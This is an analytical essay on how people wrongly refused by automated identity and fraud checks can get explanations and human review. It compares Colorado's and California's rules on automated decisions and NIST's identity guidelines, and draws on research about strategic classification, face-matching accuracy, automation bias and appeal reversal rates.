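She might have a better argument if the agency later rejected her application because she had not proved her identity. She could accept that the face check was fraud prevention but argue that the rejection was a separate decision about a public benefit, and that the software's output had affected it. The agency would reply that the exclusion would mean little if it stopped applying whenever a failed check had consequences. The act doesn't settle this question.

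It is also unclear whether the act imposes any duties on the state agency. Its duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", which describes the private identity company better than a government agency. But the act expressly covers decisions about public benefits, and agencies make many of those. If the act doesn't bind agencies, that part of it applies only to private contractors.

Carla couldn't enforce these rights in court, because the act creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed and wasn't knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

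The act leaves existing anti-discrimination law in place. If the face check disadvantages people with facial paralysis, Carla may have a disability discrimination claim even if the act gives her no right to a review.

### Notice, access and opt-out in California

California's Office of Administrative Law approved the state's rules on 22 September 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have an extra year to comply with the part on automated decisions.

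California's rules apply only if software makes the decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires an employee who can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The rules therefore still apply if an employee only clicks "confirm".

The decision must also result in the provision or denial of financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. For these decisions, people have three main rights:

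- Before using the software, the company must explain its specific purpose, how it works and how the company would decide without it.
- Afterwards, the person can ask how the software processed their data, what output it produced and how the company used that output. The company has 45 days to answer, or 90 if it explains the delay.
- The person can opt out. If the software is already processing their data, the company must stop within 15 business days.

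The right to information is less useful for checks that run often. If a company has used the software on someone more than four times in a year, it can summarise the outputs and describe the factors that mattered on average. Someone refused on a particular day might learn only what usually affects their score.

An opt-out works poorly for a fraud check because thieves would use it too. A company can offer a human appeal instead. The reviewer must consider the information the person provides, know how to interpret the software's output and have the authority to change the decision. The appeal must be easy to use and require few steps. Unlike Colorado's right to review, the appeal has no "commercially reasonable" limit. The 45-day deadline, extendable to 90, also applies to appeals.

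### The missing security exception

The final regulations list only three exceptions to the requirement to offer an opt-out: human appeals, admission and hiring, and assigning work and pay. The last two apply only if the software works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The final regulations contain no security exception, although an earlier draft did, and a law-firm summary published by the National Law Review describes one for software used only to detect security incidents, prevent fraud or ensure physical safety.

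The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* confirms that the regulator deliberately removed the security exception. The exception was meant for the profiling of workers, students and people in public places, which the final rules no longer cover as separate categories. The regulator also considered how likely companies were to make significant decisions without human involvement. It concluded that they could protect themselves by offering a human appeal, or by rejecting an opt-out request they had good reason to believe was fraudulent.

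A company can still leave out information that would compromise its ability to detect security incidents or resist fraud, both in its advance notice and in its answer to a later request. A fraud check can therefore be subject to human appeal even if the company keeps some of how the check works secret.

The regulator also narrowed the rules in ways that matter more for access checks. It removed "access to" and "essential goods and services" from the definition of a significant decision. It dropped an example about software that controls entry to secured classrooms, and deleted a section that would have required companies to evaluate certain systems that identify people by their bodies.

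The main question now is whether a refusal denies someone a listed service. A selfie check that stops someone from renting a flat probably does, but Ben's one-minute delay in a banking app does not. Anna's nine-day lock is harder to classify. She still had an account but couldn't transfer money, and the definition of financial services includes transmitting funds.

Anna might not be able to use the rules anyway. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. This includes much of the data banks hold about their customers.

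Couriers are better protected in California, where the definition of a significant decision includes suspending independent contractors. The state's rules could therefore cover someone in Manjang's position if software suspended them without proper human involvement. Colorado's law covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which would probably exclude a self-employed courier.

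### Proving your identity in order to appeal

A person who appeals in California must first prove their identity, and the company can deny the appeal if it can't verify them within 45 days. This is a problem for people the software refused because they failed to prove their identity.

The regulations reduce this risk but don't remove it. A company should first compare what the person tells it with information it already holds, and ask for more only if that isn't enough. But if the person has a password-protected account, the company may use its normal login checks, including the one that failed.

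People who can't get into their account need another way to prove their identity. When someone requests information about an automated decision, the California Privacy Protection Agency suggests matching three pieces of personal information and obtaining a signed declaration under penalty of perjury. A company could use the same method for appeals. Carla could complete it without a camera, but an attacker with stolen personal details might also pass.

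A company can't require people to verify their identity when they ask to opt out, and the regulations specifically rule out demanding a photograph of the person with their driving licence. But a company that offers a human appeal doesn't have to offer the opt-out, so people can lose the option that doesn't require them to prove their identity.

If Carla lived in California, she couldn't use these rules. They bind businesses, and government agencies are not businesses under the state's privacy law. The list of significant decisions also leaves out public benefits. The private identity company may itself be a business, but the refusal of a public benefit still wouldn't be a significant decision.

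People covered by the rules can file a sworn complaint with the regulator, but they can't sue a company for breaking the rules. The regulator expects that 5,233 firms will have to comply with the rules on automated decisions, about 10% of the businesses in its estimate.

### What NIST requires after a refusal

NIST's guidelines are more useful for someone in Carla's position because they cover failed identity checks whether or not the refusal counts as a significant decision. NIST requires both the service that checks identities and the agency that relies on it to have a complaint process that people can find on a public website, use and track. Both must document who is responsible for it. Human staff must be able to override algorithmic outcomes, so a chatbot can't make the final decision on a complaint.

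NIST also requires a way to resolve problems with fraud checks, which can flag honest people. It recommends checking whether a phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long the applicant has had their phone or email account, and whether their address is a virtual post office box. New contact details or a virtual post office box can be signs of fraud, but they also fit someone who has just left an abusive partner and changed their phone and address.

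If someone fails an online fraud check and the service offers them a trusted referee, the referee must receive a summary of the failed checks. The applicant may learn less, because the service must stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details were correct.

Human review is mandatory in one situation. Some services compare a new applicant's face with everyone already enrolled to catch people who open several accounts, and a person must review any match before the service can block the enrolment. The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match and the service has a million users, a new applicant has about a 63% chance of matching at least one stranger. Identical twins could also match each other.

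This rule doesn't help Carla, because the software compared her selfie with only one picture. She would have to rely on the complaint process or on a referee, if the service offered one. NIST also limits the matcher's error rates, but not separately for disabled people.

NIST recommends that organisations measure how many people fail each step, how many give up, how many seek redress and how long their cases take to resolve. It suggests comparing results by age, sex or region where the data allow. An agency that did this could find people who were refused but never complained. But these measurements are recommendations, so an agency can meet the guidelines without publishing or even collecting most of them.

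### Whom the guidelines bind

The guidelines bind federal agencies, except for national security systems. State and local governments and private companies can choose to follow them. The guidelines therefore don't require Carla's state to give her a complaint process, though another law or a contract might. If the identity company also serves federal agencies, it may already have a suitable process that the state could use.

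Even a federal agency can replace a requirement in the guidelines with another control if it documents its reasons and any remaining risk. In principle, an agency that couldn't provide a required step could still comply this way.

The guidelines set no fine and give applicants no right to sue. The White House budget office and agencies' inspectors general oversee compliance under the federal information security law behind the guidelines. They can press an agency to improve its system, but they don't decide individual applications.

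The three sets of rules therefore protect different people:

| Refused person | Colorado | California | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, applying for a state benefit | Probably not covered | Not covered | Voluntary for the state |
| Someone applying for a federal benefit | Probably not covered | Not covered | Binding on the agency |
| Self-employed courier suspended by fraud software | Probably not covered | Covered if no human was properly involved | Voluntary for the company |
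| Prospective tenant who fails a selfie check that no law requires | Depends on how courts read the fraud exclusion | Probably covered if no human was properly involved | Voluntary for the landlord |

Carla's best options may come from older laws. She can ask the state agency for a reasonable alternative to the selfie under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Federal law also requires states to offer a hearing to people whose unemployment claims they deny. But the software stopped Carla before she could submit a claim, so the agency may have no denial on record. She may have to apply by phone or on paper to get a decision she can appeal.

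## How much can a refused person be told without helping attackers?

An operator can usually tell refused people how to prove who they are without revealing how its gate scored them. The case for telling them less, or nothing, has three premises and a conclusion:

- Attackers receive refusals too, and the operator can't tell which refused people they are.
- An explanation reveals what the gate checks.
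- Attackers can act on that information faster than honest users can.
- Security checks should therefore be exempt from both explanation and human review.

Each premise is partly true. Together they justify withholding some explanations, but they give no reason to deny anyone a review.

### Who receives the explanation

Attackers' share of refusals varies widely between gates. In the earlier example of a service with a million genuine logins, attackers accounted for 990 of the 10,990 refusals, or 9%. At the benefits scheme flooded by criminals, they accounted for 99,000 of 108,000, or 92%.

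Suppose a more helpful refusal message lets in half of the wrongly refused people and 1% of the refused attackers. The login service would admit 5,000 more genuine attempts and about 10 more attacks. The benefits scheme would admit 4,500 more genuine applicants and 990 more fraudsters, so it has a much stronger reason to limit what it tells refused people.

Counting refusals can understate the danger of explaining them, because one attacker can use what they learn on thousands of accounts or sell it to others. The danger therefore depends partly on whether an explanation concerns a single attempt, such as a picture that was too dark, or a rule that applies to every account.

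### What an explanation reveals

NIST requires identity services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which of the details they entered match reliable records. The rule is meant to stop "data washing", in which an attacker removes anything suspicious from stolen personal details.

Suppose a thief has ten possible values for each of three details. If the service marked each detail right or wrong, ten attempts would be enough to find all three. If it reported only that something didn't match, the thief might have to try all 1,000 combinations, and a limit on attempts would normally stop them first. The vague message also makes it harder for honest applicants to correct mistakes, because someone who mistypes a postcode has to recheck every detail.

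The rule is narrow, however, and doesn't stop a service from telling someone that their selfie was blurred. NIST also advises services to list the documents they accept and explain how they will check them, so much of what they check is already public. It further advises them to give unsuccessful applicants clear instructions for other ways to prove their identity.

Explanations that are harmless individually can together reveal enough to reconstruct a model. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) mention a campaign to reconstruct SCHUFA's credit score by crowdsourcing. They suggest that a model's owner could calculate the minimum number of explanations needed to reconstruct the model. An operator could use that number to decide how much detail is safe.

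### How people adapt to a rule

Attackers can often act faster than honest users because they can automate thousands of attempts, while Carla can't change her face. But an honest user can retake a dark picture in seconds, and Anna can get her security key from a drawer far more easily than a thief can.

Strategic classification is the study of how people respond to decision rules. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) sets out the standard model, in which people weigh the benefit of a better result against what it would take to change their data or behaviour. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives the example of a university that publishes its admission rule, after which applicants study harder, retake exams or pay for tutoring.

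Some of these responses are welcome. *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (2020) looks for rules that lead people to improve their true outcome as well as their predicted one. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), rules stay more reliable when they use features that cause the outcome, because features merely associated with it lose that link as people adapt. Studying harder may make a student more likely to graduate, but joining a club just to impress the university probably won't.

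Identity is different because a thief can't become the account's owner, only imitate the owner. How much the operator can disclose therefore depends on how much imitation costs. If an account is worth $500 to a thief, the operator can announce that it accepts evidence that would cost $5,000 to fake, but it has good reason to keep secret a signal that costs $5 to imitate.

Transparency makes adaptation more likely, according to *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), which includes fraud detection among its examples. But secrecy can also backfire. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and learns after each decision whether it was right. In the open version, people know the current rule, and those who can't meet it change nothing. In the secret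 version, people know only the past rules and guess the current one from a weighted average of them. Each rule in the average counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, where γ is between 0 and 1.

In the worst case, secrecy multiplied the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) or by *k*, depending on the setting. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. The second factor, *k*, is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. Secrecy leads to more mistakes partly because people who guess wrongly change their data for nothing, which makes the data harder to learn from. An honest traveller refused without a reason might likewise switch networks, then browsers, then phones, and look more suspicious each time.

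Unlike in the model, the operator of a login gate often never learns whether a refused person was genuine, and banks don't publish their old fraud rules. The result also assumes that some rule would judge everyone correctly after they had adapted to it. It is a good counterexample to the claim that secrecy always reduces mistakes, but it doesn't show that a bank should publish its rules.

Attackers' speed advantage isn't fixed either. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that a decision-maker can change which side reacts to the other by changing how often it updates its rule. An operator that updates its rule often may leave attackers less time to use what they've learned, but its advice to honest users may also go out of date sooner.

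All of these models describe real thieves only roughly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites recent evidence that people who try to manipulate decisions behave substantially differently from the rational planners researchers usually assume.

### Explanations designed for loans

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining decisions without revealing the model behind them. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

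The explanation assumes that everything else stays the same and ideally describes the smallest change that would have led to approval. Describing several possible changes may be more useful, because a person may be able to make one but not another. The borrower can use the explanation to understand the refusal, challenge it if the lender has the wrong income on file, or decide whether to apply again after a pay rise.

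Ustun and colleagues study what they call recourse, which is a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing things within their control. Reducing a debt counts, but becoming younger doesn't. Their software searches for the easiest action that works:

minimise cost(*a*), subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* being an action the person can take

Here *x* is the person's current data, *a* is the change and *f* is the model. If no action meets the conditions, the person has no recourse. Otherwise, the software can list several options, such as going from five credit cards to three or cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

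Both ideas suit credit decisions better than identity checks. A borrower who follows the advice may become more likely to repay, which benefits the lender too. Ustun and colleagues warn that advice can do harm if it changes only the prediction, because the borrower may then get a loan they can't repay.

A genuine user such as Carla has nothing comparable to improve, because she is already the person on her driving licence. It would be accurate to tell her that she would have passed if her selfie had looked more like the licence photo, but she couldn't act on that. An impostor who followed the same advice would become harder to detect.

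Security can also work against recourse. A model that uses only features people can't change gives nobody recourse, yet Ustun and colleagues note that such features can make a model harder to manipulate. Faces and fingerprints appeal partly for this reason, but using them leaves wrongly refused people dependent on a fallback route.

An operator can sometimes provide recourse without explaining anything. Ustun and colleagues tested credit models on the records of 30,000 people and found that some of them had no recourse because a model permanently marked anyone who had ever defaulted. They suggest marking only recent defaults. A gate could similarly let old failures expire. Manjang's failed selfie check from December 2020 was still on his record when Uber suspended him the following April.

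American credit law accepts some risk of gaming. Lenders must give reasons for refusals, partly to teach people how to get credit, and credit bureaus offer simulators that show how various actions would change a score. This is a weak precedent for identity checks, because borrowers can use the information to become more creditworthy.

### Four levels of disclosure

| What the operator tells the person | Use to an honest user | Use to an impostor |
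|---|---|---|
| No reason | Very little, as they can only guess or try again | Shows only that the attempt failed |
| The step that failed | Helps with problems they can fix, such as a dark picture | Shows which check to work on |
| The evidence that would settle the matter | Offers a way in even if they can't fix the cause | Gives requirements that are hard to meet without the real person's evidence |
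| The full factors | Gives detailed grounds for a challenge, but is hard to understand | Shows which signals to imitate and how closely |

It is often best to tell a refused person what evidence would settle their case, which can reveal less about the access system than naming the step they failed. A bank could tell Anna to use her security key or visit a branch without revealing whether her network, her browser or something else caused the lock. A thief would learn only what the bank could publish on its website. This works only if Anna has the key or can reach a branch, and if the staff there are hard to deceive.

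Telling users which step failed works better when they can fix the problem immediately. It does little for Carla, whose next selfie will probably fail too. It also becomes dangerous if the step is so specific that naming it confirms to an attacker that a stolen detail is correct.

The full factors would rarely help an honest user get in, whereas a skilled attacker might learn a great deal from them.

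The operator can also give the reason later. Once Anna has proved her identity at a branch, the bank can safely tell her that an unfamiliar network caused the lock. It should still leave out exact scores and thresholds, because criminals can hold genuine accounts too. Someone wrongly listed as dead needs to know about the error to get it corrected, but the operator can wait to tell them until a referee has confirmed their identity.

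### Review without full disclosure

A reviewer can see information that the applicant can't, so a need for secrecy doesn't justify refusing a review. An employee could compare Carla's selfie with her licence and tell her only the result. She would get a new decision, and an impostor in her place would learn nothing about how the software works.

Wachter and colleagues similarly argue that, under the GDPR, explaining the original decision has no practical effect on the new one if a human decides the case afresh and disregards the software's assessment. They also conclude that the GDPR doesn't make an explanation a precondition for contesting a decision.

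Existing rules already give reviewers more information than applicants. Under NIST's guidelines, trusted referees receive a summary of failed fraud checks that the applicant may not see. Colorado's act, where it applies, lets companies withhold explanations that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes, but still requires reviewers to know the principal factors. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling also lets authorities and courts examine trade secrets that the person may never see.

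Attackers can also ask for reviews and may deceive the reviewer. This risk is a reason to train reviewers and require good evidence, however much or little the operator explains about a refusal.

More seriously, people may not know what evidence to send. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that a right to complain is ineffective without information people can act on. It cites Ligue des droits humains (C-333/22), a case about information the police had withheld, in which the Court held that people need to know enough to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

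Manjang's experience supports BEUC's argument. He asked for a person to look at his photos, but if Uber's later account is right, he needed to explain suspicious logins that nobody had described to him. Uber could have asked where he was when the logins occurred without revealing how its system scored them. Asking would have hinted that location mattered, but it would have let him respond to the actual suspicion.

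BEUC also wants companies that withhold an explanation to say why within a short, fixed time. Its proposal concerns the AI Act's right to an explanation, which doesn't cover most identity checks, but the same duty would be useful for those checks. The refused person would at least know that the operator was withholding something, and could ask a regulator to review it.

Regulators are unlikely to reopen Anna's account within nine days, but they can examine all the factors in confidence and look for problems that affect many people. Ustun and colleagues suggest that the law could require an audit of how many people have recourse and how difficult it is to use. In one test, they trained a credit model on data that excluded people under 35. To get approval, the median young adult would have had to move at least one feature, such as the number of open credit lines, by 66 percentile points. With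 a model trained on all ages, the figure was 14 points.

An operator could publish a similar audit of its fallback routes without disclosing a single signal or threshold.

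## Does human review correct wrong refusals?

Human review corrects some wrong refusals, but it can miss most of them even if the reviewers are good. The refused person has to reach a reviewer, and the reviewer needs better evidence than the automated system had and must be willing to overrule it. Online platforms publish figures on appeals, a Dutch court has examined how Uber's staff reviewed fraud alerts, and psychologists have measured how well people compare faces. None of this work follows wrongly refused people from the refusal to the result of a review, so any estimate of the share that review corrects has to combine separate pieces of evidence.

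### Reaching a reviewer

The largest recent figures come from online platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act. In February 2026, the European Commission reported that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms had reversed about 30% of them (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). These decisions include removed posts and reduced visibility as well as suspended accounts, so the figures are only a rough guide to appeals at a bank or a benefits portal. The figures do show that operators can handle very large numbers of appeals.

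MyJoyOnline reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC in one year about bans from Instagram and Facebook, complaining that they could not appeal or speak to anyone at Meta, which owns both. Meta often lifted a ban once the BBC raised the case, which suggests that a review would have overturned some of these bans. The number of complaints doesn't show how common the problem is, because these people chose to contact a broadcaster.

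Users can also go to an independent dispute body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. It received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, but only about a third fell within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). In the year to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes (Euronews, 2026).

### A reviewer with nothing to review

A case taken to Appeals Centre Europe may still not be examined. The centre says that in the vast majority of account suspensions, platforms are "unable or unwilling" to send the content its reviewers need. MyJoyOnline reports that Meta sent relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about banned accounts, or about 2%.

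If a platform sends nothing in an eligible case, Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default. The platform doesn't have to comply, so a user can win by default and remain locked out without anyone having checked whether the ban was justified. The Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes weekly messages from users who feel the process has let them down.

### Uber's reviewers in court

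On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber's reviewers had files to look at in that case.

Uber argued that people had made these decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Under its protocols, they were to consider other facts that might confirm or rule out fraud. One thing the software looked for was a driver cancelling many rides in a short time (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*).

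The court rejected this argument for three of the four drivers, for several reasons:

- Uber's own privacy statement described such deactivations as automated decisions.
- The messages to these drivers did not say what they had done.
- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome, or what qualifications and knowledge they had.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

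The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Biber notes that the court also considered the risk team's location in Kraków, Poland. The location seems less important than the lack of contact with drivers, since an employee in Kraków could have phoned a driver in London.

The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed the driver before the deactivation, and the message named the conduct at issue, so the court found it plausible that a human had really been involved. The judgment dealt with the drivers' data protection rights and did not establish whether any of them had committed fraud.

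Uber said the court had failed to recognise its "meaningful human review", which a lower court had accepted, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber added that the case concerned only a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

The drivers won, but in October 2023 a lower court found that Uber still hadn't given two of them the information the appeal court had ordered. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied more detail about the human review but nothing meaningful about the software's logic. The penalty was growing by €4,000 a day.

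A driver can also lose the right to an explanation if a human is involved in the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the judgments, criticises the court for limiting that right to decisions made solely by software. A company that adds a genuine reviewer may have no duty under this rule to explain the software, even if the software's alert largely determined the result. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

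The Dutch regulator fined Uber in 2026 for temporarily deactivating drivers for suspected fraud without human intervention, according to CNIL. Uber says its policies include human reviews (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

### How well people compare faces

Someone who reviews a failed selfie check may assume that comparing the two pictures is easy. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested how well staff at the Sydney passport office matched faces. They had done this as part of their job for more than eight years on average.

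In one test, 34 students walked up to the desks of 30 officers. A laptop showed each officer a photograph of either the student or a similar-looking student, and the officer had ten seconds to decide whether it was valid. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of valid photographs and accepted 14% of false ones. The task was easier than real work because the valid photographs were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each lookalike from just 17 people of the same sex.

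Two years later, 27 officers and 38 other students compared pairs of photographs with no time limit. Each pair contained a new photograph and either a two-year-old one or one from an official document. Together, the two groups recognised 70.9% of the genuine pairs, wrongly rejecting about three in ten. They correctly rejected 89.4% of the pairs that showed different people. White and colleagues suggest that people come to look less like their old photographs but no more like anyone else's.

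When a person's licence photo is old, the same change in appearance that caused the gate to refuse them can cause the reviewer to refuse them too. The 29% error rate is also far above the 1% limit that NIST sets for software matchers in identity proofing, although the two rates come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

Training and experience did not solve the problem. All but three of the 49 officers in the research had completed a course in comparing faces feature by feature, yet overall they were about as accurate as the students. Length of service didn't predict accuracy in any of the tests. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely find out whether they were right. A legal duty to train reviewers, such as Colorado's, may therefore achieve little unless the training improves their accuracy.

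Choosing the right reviewers looks more promising. Individual scores in the study ranged from below 70% to 100%, on tasks where guessing would give 50%. An operator could test candidate reviewers on pairs whose true answer it knows, then give the hardest appeals to the highest scorers.

Picking one face from several is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of possible matches that commercial software had produced from real passport photographs. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained students, and made errors on about half of the lists. NIST requires a similar check before a service can block a new user as a duplicate, so the user may have to rely on a reviewer who is no better at the task than anyone else.

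### How the machine's verdict changes the reviewer's

A reviewer usually knows that the gate has refused the person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin measured how much such knowledge matters in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. The volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the pictures showed different people to certain that they showed the same person.

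One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers told them came from either a computer or a human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the faces. The table includes the Sydney photograph test for comparison, and counts "not sure" answers in Maryland as rejections.

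| Who compared the faces | Genuine pairs wrongly rejected | Pairs of different people wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues: officers and students, photo against older photo | 29% | 11% |
| Howard and colleagues: volunteers with no label | 30% | 19% |
| Howard and colleagues: label "same person" | 28% | 25% |
| Howard and colleagues: label "different people" | 34% | 17% |

The label changed how similar two faces had to look before a volunteer called them the same person, much as an operator changes a gate's threshold. It didn't measurably reduce the volunteers' ability to tell faces apart. The effect was almost identical whether the label supposedly came from a human or a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

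Suppose a gate has refused 1,000 genuine users and 100 impostors, and reviewers perform like these volunteers. They admit 660 of the genuine users and 17 of the impostors if they know the gate's verdict, and 700 and 19 if they don't. Reviewers who know the verdict therefore reject 340 genuine users, but they would reject about 300 of them anyway because comparing faces is hard. They reject the other 40 or so because they defer to the gate. That number is uncertain because the volunteers' results with the "different people" label differed only slightly from their results with no label.

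Deference could be stronger at work. Volunteers with a paper test have no reason to fear blame for overruling a machine, whereas a bank employee who lets in a thief may have to explain the decision. Other experiments suggest when the machine's influence grows:

- In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge a pair without one. They followed the labels even when the researchers told them to ignore them.
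- Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a stronger effect when masks covered part of the face.
- *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found a stronger effect when people had to hurry.

The mask result raises a concern about applicants like Carla. If reviewers rely more on the machine when a face is hard to judge, they may rely on it most for people with facial differences. None of these experiments tested that.

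Reviewers could also defer less to the software as they gain experience. Howard and colleagues suggest that border staff who see many false alarms may get into the habit of explaining alarms away. That habit would help genuine travellers, but also an impostor whom the software had correctly stopped.

An operator can limit the machine's influence by asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the gate's decision. The reviewers must also judge some pairs that the gate accepted, or they will know that every case is a refusal. For many appeals, it is better not to rely on faces at all. If Carla's reviewer can also check a second document or speak to someone who can vouch for her, the reviewer's skill at matching faces matters less.

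### Can a promise of review make things worse?

Green (2021) argues more generally, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors, so requiring human oversight doesn't remove the harm. Green also argues that the requirement reassures officials and the public, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected and avoid responsibility for the damage.

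Suppose Carla's state agency knows that its face check fails many people with facial paralysis, but approves the check because an employee can review every refusal. If the employee confirms most refusals, the promise of review has made a bad system easier to adopt without making it much safer.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's premise. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory system. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that people also sometimes introduce errors into outputs that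 were accurate or fair.

Other scholars see more value in oversight. Biber accepts that reviewers may defer to machines but still considers human oversight crucial, partly because a person can forgive a trivial mistake such as a misspelled name on a benefit application. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, examine oversight as a means to fairness under the EU's AI Act. The Act recognises that people tend to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that Article 22 of the GDPR has so far not addressed this problem, and that following the Act's oversight rules would not by itself prove that a human had made the decision.

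Green's argument is more convincing for routine approval than for appeals. An employee who signs off a score has little to add to it, and the professionals in the lending and hiring experiment were in much the same position. In an appeal, the refused person can supply information the software didn't have, such as a boarding pass or an explanation for four odd logins. But even an excellent appeals process can give an operator an excuse to keep a system that refuses the same people every day.

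### What reversal rates leave out

Reversal rates vary widely. Automattic approved 42% of user appeals on Tumblr, the blogging platform it owns, in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates. According to the Commission's figures, platforms as a whole reversed about 30% of contested decisions. Appeals Centre Europe overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on in its first reporting period.

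The Centre's figure includes default rulings, as TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* shows. For example, a dispute body might issue 100 rulings, 60 of them against the platform by default because it sent nothing. If reviewers examined the content in the other 40 cases and sided with the user in 20, the body would report that it overturned 80% of decisions, although its reviewers disagreed with only half of those they examined.

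Even if reviewers examine every appeal and judge it correctly, the reversal rate applies only to people who appealed. Suppose a gate refuses 100,000 attempts, 2,000 people appeal and 1,600 win. The reversal rate is 80%, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%, because nobody has checked the other 98,000.

The true share is not necessarily lower than 80%, either. Attackers may not bother to appeal, and people with strong evidence may be more likely to, which would both raise the reversal rate. But people who have failed many times may have given up, and some of them may have had the strongest cases. A low reversal rate would be just as ambiguous, because the gate could be accurate or the reviewers could be deferring to it.

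### The errors that stand

Suppose a gate wrongly refuses 10,000 people in a year. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, reviewers correct 800 errors and 9,200 stand. Review then corrects only 8% of the wrong refusals, although the operator can truthfully report that 80% of wrongly refused people who appeal succeed.

| Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
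|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 800 | 9,200 |
| 10% | 100% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 80% | 1,600 | 8,400 |
| 50% | 80% | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Perfect reviewers would correct only 200 more errors, whereas doubling the number of appeals would correct 800 more. An operator with figures like these should put a clear "ask a person to check" button on the refusal screen before spending money on better reviewers. The operator would need more staff to handle the extra appeals, though, and hurried reviewers may accept the gate's decision more often.

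### Feeding the findings back into the gate

Review can help people who never appeal if the operator uses it to find out why the gate failed. Suppose staff study the 800 successful appeals and find that 500 of them (62.5%) arose because the liveness check rejects people who can't close one eye. If these people were as likely to appeal and win as others who were wrongly refused, this fault caused about 6,250 of the 10,000 wrong refusals.

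The operator can then repair the check and invite everyone refused at that step to try again. Of the people wrongly refused there, 500 have already gained access on appeal. If the other 5,750 return and pass, the number of uncorrected errors falls from 9,200 to 3,450 without any further appeals. The following year, with the same number of genuine attempts, the repaired system would wrongly refuse 3,750 people instead of 10,000. At the same appeal and success rates, reviewers would correct 300 of those errors, again leaving 3,450.

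The invitation will not reach everyone, and some people will have lost the benefit or job they were applying for. The estimate of 6,250 could also be wrong because it is based on appeals. If people who can't close one eye appeal half as often as others, the estimate is too low. Checking a random sample of all refusals would give a better one.

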